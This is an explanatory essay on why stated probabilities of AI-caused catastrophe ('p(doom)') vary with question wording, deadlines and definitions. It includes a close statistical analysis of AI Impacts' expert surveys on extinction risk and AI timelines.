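# Why p(doom) answers change with question wording, time horizon and definition

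## What a p(doom) number leaves unsaid

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, gives no percentage and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

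The expression started as shorthand among people in the San Francisco Bay Area and on internet forums who worried about AI and were used to putting probabilities on their beliefs. In 2023 the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic", a phrase that Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's thread on X drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

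In a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon with an estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". A few weeks later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In November Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, as Wilkins reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026).

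Readers can't use these numbers to rank the three people by how worried they are. Hubinger's figure is a minimum and covers ten years. Irving's statement has no deadline. Christiano's even chance is of takeover, which some or most people might survive, and it applies only to the fastest route. The three may disagree sharply or hardly at all. One person could hold all three views at once: a 12% chance of extinction by 2036, a 50% chance eventually, and an even chance of takeover if companies race.

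### Five things a question has to fix

A question about p(doom) has a definite answer only if it specifies the outcome, the cause, the deadline, the assumed conditions and the response format.

People who give a p(doom) number may be referring to different outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has spoken of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the two side by side as estimates of the same danger. Shendruk defines doom as human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, though things could go really badly without extinction. One example is disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI distinguished between the outcomes, writing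 that he did not know his probability for literal extinction but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go poorly.

A p(doom) number needs a stated cause because people could die out for reasons other than AI, and because it is unclear what counts as "caused by AI". For Axios, doom could come from bad actors who turn powerful AI into a weapon or from systems that no one can control. A respondent who thinks only of rogue systems will leave out an engineered pandemic that terrorists planned with a chatbot's help. The mathematician Gowers (2026) specifies both outcome and cause in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* before discussing any probability, using "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI.

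The September coverage misreported deadlines more than anything else. Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which most readers would take to mean around 2030. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Leong (2026) attributed the 2036 date to Coxon in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated the figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, the same date that appears in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over the ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years.

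"By 2030" is a fixed deadline, so the period it covers shrinks each year, while "within the next decade" always covers the ten years after the question is asked. Some warnings give a deadline but no probability. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported a warning by Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, in *Rising concerns over advanced AI models and safety* (2026). The report's Malayalam headline means that humans could face extinction in three years, but "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 70%.

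Conditions can move a number as much as a deadline can. Christiano's coin flip is a conditional estimate, meaning a probability given on an assumption. To get from there to an overall probability, one needs to know how likely the assumption is and what happens if it fails. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that developers take the fastest route, a 50% chance of takeover if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Then:

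P(takeover) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

The same person can truthfully answer "50%" or "26%", depending on whether the question includes a condition. Reporters also add and drop conditions. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) presented Hubinger's estimate as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition and gives the estimate as greater than 10%.

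The ">" in ">10%" is part of the response format, the form in which a person gives the answer. That answer fits a belief of 11% and a belief of 90% equally well. Hinton gives a range. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano answered in words in September, seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nobody can convert "meaningful" into a percentage with any confidence. Even a plain percentage needs interpreting, because a person may say 50% to mean even odds or to mean "I have no idea". Irving claims no precision for the 50%, according to a summary of Irving's essay in *Media Monitor* (2026).

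The table shows how much each quoted statement specifies. It includes another estimate Christiano gave in the same November talk, about AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

| Statement | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Condition | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans killed | AI | Next decade | None stated | Lower bound: >10% |
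| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | Development of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | AI | None stated | Fastest, easiest development | "Coin flip" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Normal life ends through death, enslavement or collateral damage | AI misalignment | One year | None stated | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | AI, by implication | None stated | None stated | 25% |

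Wilkins opens by saying the 50% chance applies "over the next year or so", but in the quoted remarks, Christiano attached the one-year limit only to the 20% figure.

### Whether to drop the term

Some people who work on AI risk think everyone should stop saying p(doom), mainly because it is ambiguous. The number might be the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two hundred, or soon after someone builds human-level AI. Disagreement over the ten-year figure may be about whether today's language models can lead to human-level AI, while disagreement over the last figure is more likely to be about how hard such a system is to make safe. Two people who exchange only numbers can't tell which question they disagree about, and if both say 20%, they may wrongly conclude that they agree. Critics also object that a single number makes the risk look fixed, when it depends on what governments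 and companies do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Shendruk calls a p(doom) number "a hunch with a percent sign" that rests on no data and no agreed method. Hinton largely agrees, telling CNN in an interview quoted by Scribner that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". This is a serious objection to treating p(doom) as a forecast, but a weaker one to surveys of opinion, which are meant to record hunches.

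Defenders reply that a rough shared number is still useful. Words like "probably not" cover different ranges for different people, and anyone choosing between ways to reduce the risk needs some idea of its size. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which couldn't be calculated from a word like "unlikely". The policy question also leaves open which government would carry out the policy and how low the risk must fall before the policy counts as having prevented extinction. A compromise is to give the numbers as ranges, and to report the danger of building superintelligence soon with present techniques separately from the overall danger.

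The defenders seem to have the better case when p(doom) comes up in conversation, because the other person can always ask what the number means. But the critics seem to have the better case when it is used to measure change over time, since someone asked "what's your p(doom)?" in 2025 and again in 2026 can interpret the question differently each time.

### Waves, panels and averages

A survey can at least put the question in writing. Survey researchers have a few terms for the steps that follow and for the errors that can still occur.

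A wave is one round of a repeated survey; AI Impacts, for example, has surveyed AI researchers in several waves. A panel is a survey that goes back to the same people, as when 500 researchers who answered in 2025 get the questionnaire again in 2026. Within-person change is the difference between one person's answers in two waves, such as a rise of three percentage points from 5% to 8%. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording, when the wordings ask about the same thing or nearly the same thing. For example, people who give extinction a 10% chance might give survival an 80% chance, rather than 90%, if asked about survival instead. Researchers can detect this with a split ballot, which randomly assigns respondents to different wordings. Half get the extinction question and half the survival question, and if the probability of extinction implied by their answers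 differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

Panels are especially valuable here because p(doom) answers are so lopsided. In a 2022 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, answers about extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, while the highest group median was 4.75%, as Shendruk reports. With answers like that, the mean (the sum divided by the number of people) and the median (the middle answer) can be far apart. Suppose ten people answer, in percent:

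0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 9, 75

Among the ten respondents, the median is 2% and the mean is 10%. Three quarters of the mean comes from one person, who answered 75%. If that person skips the next wave and everyone else repeats their answer, the mean drops to about 2.8% and the median stays at 2%. A journalist could then report that concern had collapsed, although nobody had changed their mind. If instead the nine lower answers all double and the 75% stays the same, the median doubles to 4%, but the mean rises only to 12.5%. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, but it can stay the same while a minority of very worried people grows.

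### Three sources of a changed answer

Following the same people removes the problem of who answered. It leaves three reasons why one person's answer might differ between waves:

change in answer = change in belief + change in how the question works + random error

In symbols, let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be a person's beliefs in waves 1 and 2, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the answers. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the ways in which the question turns a belief into an answer in each wave. These depend on the five parts above and also on how the person reads them. Finally, let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be random error, such as a careless guess or a passing mood. Each answer is then *y* = *f*(*b*) + *e*, and the difference between the two is:

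*y*₂ − *y*₁ = [*f*₁(*b*₂) − *f*₁(*b*₁)] + [*f*₂(*b*₂) − *f*₁(*b*₂)] + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

*f*₁(*b*₂) − *f*₁(*b*₁) is the change in belief as measured by the original question. *f*₂(*b*₂) − *f*₁(*b*₂) is the effect of the new question on the answer of someone whose belief is now *b*₂. This second term is zero under measurement invariance, which means that the same belief produces the same answer in every wave, apart from random error. Identical wording does not always guarantee invariance, because "before 2100" covers a shorter period each year.

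A respondent could say 10% in one survey wave and 20% in the next for different reasons. Both waves may have asked about extinction, and a year of news may have persuaded her that it is twice as likely. Or her beliefs may be the same, but the second wave asked about "extinction or permanent disempowerment", and she has always given each of these a separate 10%. The difference could also be random error, if she has only a vague sense that the risk is between 10% and 20% and happened to name the bottom of that range one year and the top the next.

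A change in wording can also cancel out a change in belief. Suppose a respondent first gives extinction a 10% chance. Later she is more hopeful and gives extinction and disempowerment 5% each, but the question now covers both. She answers 10% again, even though her estimate for extinction has halved.

Christiano's public statements may be an example of this. In May 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10% to 20%, as Bove reported in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). That estimate can't be soundly compared with the coin flip, which depends on the fastest route, or with the "maybe 20 percent" of November 2026, which covers a wider set of harms. The first comparison would suggest a steep rise and the second a steady view. But the November 2026 figure also covers just one year, so Christiano may well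 have become much more worried about the near term.

Asking more people does not remove the effect of changing the question. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a changed question can push many respondents' answers in the same direction, and a bigger sample then only makes the shifted estimate more precise.

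## AI Impacts: four questions about extinction-level outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's future four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI is useful here because it contains split ballots. Each wave goes to a new list of recent authors, so the survey isn't a panel.

The latest published results are from 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. In November, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, was still using the 2023 answers to compare humans with 241 language models.

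### Who takes part

The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published at either conference the year before, and 738 responded. The 2023 survey added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and got 2,778 responses from the 18,459 addresses that worked, a response rate of 15%. The rate was about 17% in 2022 and somewhat higher in 2016.

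The results could be badly wrong if the 85% of invitees who didn't respond think differently from those who did. To reduce this risk, the organizers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about extinction had no special reason to open the invitation. They also offered each respondent $50, because the response rate in a pilot was much higher among people they paid.

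AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also collected details of people who had not answered. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. This hardly affects the results, because senior authors who did take part gave similar answers, with 59% seeing at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond. They tended to give higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate would make the published numbers slightly too low.

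### The four wordings

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One, which went to all respondents, was about overall impact. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". HLMI is AI Impacts' term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

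At the end of the survey, each person got one of three direct questions. All three start with "What probability do you put on", and all three have the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The differences are in the cause and the deadline:

- The general question has "future AI advances" as the cause and no deadline.
- The control question has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause and no deadline.
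- The 100-year question has "future AI advances" as the cause and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

In 2023, a random half of respondents got the general question and a quarter got each of the others. The table gives Grace and colleagues' results. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the answers vary.

| Question | 2022 mean (SD) | 2022 median | 2022 answers | 2023 mean (SD) | 2023 median | 2023 answers |
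|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15.7% (22.1) | 5% | 149 | 16.2% (23) | 5% | 1,321 |
| Control | 20.5% (26.2) | 10% | 162 | 19.4% (26) | 10% | 661 |
| 100-year | Not asked | – | – | 14.4% (22.2) | 5% | 655 |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 14% | 5% | 559 | 9% | 5% | 2,704 |

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 nevertheless announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts says it wanted to include outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, so that share may be low.

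### Why the narrower question gets the higher number

The control question covers only some of the outcomes the general question covers. If people lose control of an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, AI advances have caused human extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction while people remain in control of the systems, for example if terrorists use one to design a virus. So a consistent person can't give the control question a higher probability than the general one.

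Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the organizers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have similar beliefs. If each researcher thinks extinction through loss of control is no more likely than extinction through AI in general, the mean and median answers should be no higher for the control question. Instead, both were higher in 2022 and 2023.

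Chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference between the 2023 means is 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays because of who happened to be in each group, is:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) ≈ 1.2

The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.5 points. The 2022 difference was 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7, which could be chance on its own, but it is in the same direction. Wording probably has an effect here, though it could be as small as one point.

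One possible reason is that a specific story is easier to imagine. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which extra detail makes a scenario seem more likely even though it can only make it less likely. In one of their experiments, one group estimated the probability of a flood anywhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates. Loss of control may work like the earthquake, by giving respondents a way for the disaster to happen.

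Another possibility is that some respondents took the loss of control for granted. "What probability do you put on human inability to control" AI "causing" extinction is an awkward phrase, and a hurried reader could take it to mean "how likely is extinction if humans can't control AI?" Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that humans can't control advanced AI, a 25% chance of catastrophe if so, and a further 2% chance of catastrophe from AI in other ways. The correct answers are:

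Control question: 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%

General question: 10% + 2% = 12%

Someone with these beliefs who takes the loss of control as given will answer 25% to the control question. If all researchers had these beliefs, about a third of them would have to read the question that way for its answers to average 3.2 points higher.

Some people may also not think that "AI advances" cause a loss of control. They may blame the people who failed to keep control, or think of "advances" as technology that works as intended. In that case they made no mistake in reasoning but understood the question differently than AI Impacts intended. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking one group for the chance that humans lose control and then for the chance of catastrophe if they do. Multiplying the two would give an answer to the control question that doesn't depend on the awkward phrase.

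### How a small gap doubles the median

The effect of the wording looks much bigger in the medians than in the means. The control question's median is twice the general question's, while its mean is about a fifth higher.

People who give rough probabilities prefer round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10%, but few answer 7%. The median therefore stays at 5% until about half the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jumps.

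Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the direct question. The 51.4% must belong to the control question, because its median was 10%, which requires at least half the answers to be that high. That is about 340 of the 661 people who answered. If ten of those 340 had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

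For the same reason, the median could stay at 5% in two successive waves even if the share of respondents who give at least 10% rose from 30% to 49%. Comparisons between waves should therefore include the shares above a few thresholds as well as the median.

In the remaining comparison, answers to the general question were 1.8 points higher than answers to the 100-year question, with a standard error of 1.1. Logic requires the general answer to be at least as high, since a catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time, but the difference may be chance. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. If most respondents agree, the two questions should get nearly the same answers.

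### What AI Impacts concludes from the similar answers

These gaps between the direct questions are modest. The widest, between the control question and the 100-year question, is five points. The standard deviations are all above 22 points, so answers vary far more between researchers than between these wordings.

The median answer was 5% or 10% whichever version of the question people got, and AI Impacts regards this similarity as evidence that the result is robust. It adds that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the result can't be due to people with a special interest in the danger. The median was 5% in both academia and industry, and 10% among people who had studied in Asia. Grace and colleagues conclude that a majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar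 catastrophe.

That conclusion seems right, at least about the people who answered, though their answers are less consistent than the argument for it implies. AI Impacts reasons that if people see a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years, they must see at least a 5% chance over all time, so answers to the narrower questions set a minimum for the broader one. By the same reasoning, the control question's median of 10% implies a median of at least 10% for the general question, but the median among people who were asked the general question was 5%.

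The claim "at least 5%" holds despite this problem and is enough for AI Impacts' purposes, but not for a survey meant to detect changes in belief. If AI Impacts had used only the general question in one wave and only the control question in the next, it would have reported that the median had doubled, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

### Worry fell, or stayed the same

AI Impacts worded its overall-impact, general and control questions the same way in 2023 as in 2022, but the trend between those years still depends on the question.

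The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% on the overall-impact question, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean rose by 0.5 points on the general question and fell by 1.1 points on the control question. The medians did not change on any of the three questions. A journalist who had only the overall-impact figures for the mean and the 10% share could reasonably write that AI researchers had become much less worried in the year after ChatGPT came out.

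So few people answered the direct questions in 2022 that a real fall might have gone unnoticed. The standard errors of the two changes are 1.9 and 2.3 points. The average of the changes, weighted by precision, is a fall of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 2.7. A small fall is quite possible, but a five-point fall is not very plausible. The fall on the overall-impact question is also unlikely to be due to chance. If its answers varied as much as those to the general question, the standard error would be about 1.1 points.

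In 2022, the means for the overall-impact question and the general question were less than two percentage points apart, at 14% and 15.7%. In 2023, they were seven points apart, at 9% and 16.2%. Either the way respondents turned their beliefs into answers changed, or they changed their minds about something that affects one question much more than the other.

### Possible explanations for the split

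The first possibility is that researchers really did change their minds. On the overall-impact question, they can add probability to one category only by taking it from another. Someone who heard a lot about deepfakes and job losses in 2023 might decide that HLMI is more likely to be "on balance bad" and take five points from "extremely bad" to make room, without having thought again about extinction. The same person could repeat last year's answer to the general question, because that answer doesn't have to add up with any others. The data partly fit this explanation. The mean probability of "extremely good" outcomes also fell, so researchers had moved away from both extremes rather than simply becoming less pessimistic.

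The five categories may also help explain why the overall-impact question gets lower numbers than the general question. They make people think about how AI might turn out well or make little difference, while the direct questions are only about catastrophe. But the categories were the same in both years, so they can't have caused the fall by themselves. People's beliefs may have changed, or what they had in mind when they reached the question.

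The assumption that HLMI will exist looks like a better candidate. The overall-impact question produces a conditional estimate, while the direct questions leave open whether HLMI ever arrives. The two are connected:

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe | HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe | no HLMI)

The vertical bar means "given". If researchers became more confident that HLMI would arrive but less afraid of it, the two changes could cancel out in answers to the direct questions. There is some support for this possibility, since the survey's forecasts for the arrival of HLMI moved earlier between the waves.

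The numbers don't fit this formula, though. The overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without HLMI, so it has to lie between them. In 2023, the mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI and 16.2% for the general question. For both to be right, researchers would have to think that AI has more than a 16.2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it never reaches HLMI, and so is more dangerous if it is weaker. The true gap is probably even wider, because "extremely bad" can include outcomes less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment.

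The growth from two publication venues to six can't explain the split either. The organizers drew the groups for the direct questions at random from the same larger pool, so the change affected every question. It could lower one mean without changing the others only if authors from the new venues had unusual views on that particular question. If they made up half of the respondents and authors from NeurIPS and ICML still averaged 14%, the new venues' authors would have to average 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

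In 2023, AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions and added new ones. Half of the respondents now rated eleven worrying scenarios, including misinformation and growing inequality, before they reached the overall-impact question. This may have led them to put more probability on "on balance bad" and less on "extremely bad". The direct questions came at the end, after everyone had seen extinction mentioned. But to be the whole explanation, the list of scenarios would have had to cut the mean among those who saw it from 14% to 4%, which is hard to believe. AI Impacts has put the anonymized answers online, so anyone can compare the two halves.

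The share of respondents who answered the overall-impact question also rose, from 76% in 2022 (559 of 738) to 97% in 2023. If AI Impacts showed the question to a random three quarters of respondents in 2022, the lower share would not bias that year's mean. But if the people who gave up early were less worried, the 2022 mean was too high. For example, if the missing quarter would have averaged 5%, the 2022 mean for everyone would have been about 12%, and the fall would have been three points instead of five.

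It seems most likely that several of these effects combined, perhaps with some real change in belief, but the published averages don't show how much each contributed. So far, the answers to only one of the questions support the claim that AI researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining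 that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. In the FAQ, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest.

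The results only partly support Dietterich. Of the four questions, only the one about overall impact assumes HLMI, and it had the lowest mean, so there is no sign that this assumption inflated the answers. But there is some evidence for the broader complaint that the survey steers people towards extinction. The mean was 9% when extinction was an example of one outcome among five, and 16.2% when the question was only about extinction. Van Erven's remedy would not necessarily make the answers less alarming, because the control question is the most specific about how the catastrophe would happen and had the highest mean.

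Dietterich's refusal also raises the problem of non-response bias, because people who think the danger is nonsense may be the least willing to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about it. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts the share is really that high. Since 85% of those invited did not respond, this group would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the true median would be the respondents' 45th percentile, which is still 5% for the direct questions taken together. The mean answer to the general question would drop from 16.2% to about 14.8%.

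This kind of bias doesn't distort comparisons between waves as long as it stays the same size. But it could easily grow, because the survey has become well known and people who dislike it can now recognize the invitation and decline it. If a tenth of the respondents to the general question had been skeptics who answered 0%, and all of them declined the next survey, the mean would rise from 16.2% to 18% without anyone becoming more worried.

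## AI Impacts: timing questions and the effect of deadlines

Rewording AI Impacts' questions about dates changes the answer by decades, whereas rewording its direct questions about extinction changed the mean answer by at most five percentage points. The dates matter for p(doom) because estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 requires estimating, at least implicitly, when AI will be capable of causing one.

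### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts describes the point at which machines outperform people at all work in two ways, and gives each description to different respondents. One, HLMI, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, full automation of labor (FAOL), is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so work that machines could do counts even if employers still hire people to do it.

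Grace and colleagues report these dates for the group as a whole:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks that make up a job such as a surgeon's. Even if an occupation involves more than its tasks, it is hard to see why automating the rest would take another 69 years.

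Besides the difference in definitions, only the HLMI respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Fear of war or collapse could therefore explain some of the delay in the FAOL dates, but probably not all of it. In a reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives 2051 as the year when FAOL reaches 20% under AI Impacts' method. HLMI is slightly above 50% by then. For the assumption to account for the whole gap, researchers would have to see at most a 40% chance that science escapes major disruption until 2051 (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If most AI researchers expected such disruption within three decades, that finding would have drawn more attention than the dates.

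The order of the questions may better explain why FAOL dates are later than HLMI dates. Before they reached FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They named computing and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 mentions. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them, while an HLMI respondent may have pictured a typical task. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

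Some people may also have overlooked the instruction about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of the report, but human researchers checked it and left this misreading in. A researcher hurrying through a survey could make the same mistake. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

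### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also asks its timing questions in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of respondents to each version for all their timing questions.

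The two versions should lead to the same forecast. Instead, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The difference is already there in the median raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
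| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who had to find the year for a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 20 years. People who had to find the chance for 20 years typically said 30%, and only reached 50% at 40 years. (The mismatch between 40 and 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.)

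Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. One possible cause of the gap is that skeptics can express their view more easily under fixed years. A researcher who thinks HLMI will probably never exist can enter 0% for all three periods. Under fixed probabilities, she has to name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, and no such year exists if she sees more than a 10% chance of "never". Some respondents did write "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years. A few such entries are enough to explain the mean answer of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. Other skeptics may have entered a large number that was still too small to reflect what they believed.

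A survey about another AI milestone fits this explanation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. It also fixed the date for some respondents and the probability for others, and found no significant difference in the median forecast between the two formats. But the public's answers differed widely at high probabilities. The median year was 2075 when the probability was fixed at 90%, yet the median probability was only 60% when the year was fixed at 2100. Respondents asked for a year could not answer "never", and in a separate question the median member of the public gave "never" a 25% chance.

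The same problem makes fixed-probability questions a poor way to ask about p(doom). Someone who puts the total risk at 10% cannot name a year in which the chance of extinction reaches 50%.

### How the answers become a date

Each respondent supplies three points. To turn these into one date for the whole group, Grace and colleagues first fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

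Adamczewski tried other curves, including a type that passes exactly through all three points, and found that they hardly changed the group's date. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often misses at least one of the points. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. By Adamczewski's informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Such errors largely disappear in an average over hundreds of people, but they would be serious in a panel, which is meant to measure how much each person's answers change.

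The method of averaging makes a much bigger difference. Suppose five researchers give these probabilities for 2050 and 2100:

2050: 2%, 5%, 10%, 70%, 95% (mean 36%, median 10%)

2100: 5%, 60%, 90%, 98%, 100% (mean 71%, median 90%)

The median starts below the mean and ends above it, because a few enthusiasts pull the mean up in the early years and a few skeptics hold it down later. The same pattern appears in the real data. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents gives probabilities near 0% and another gives probabilities near 100%.

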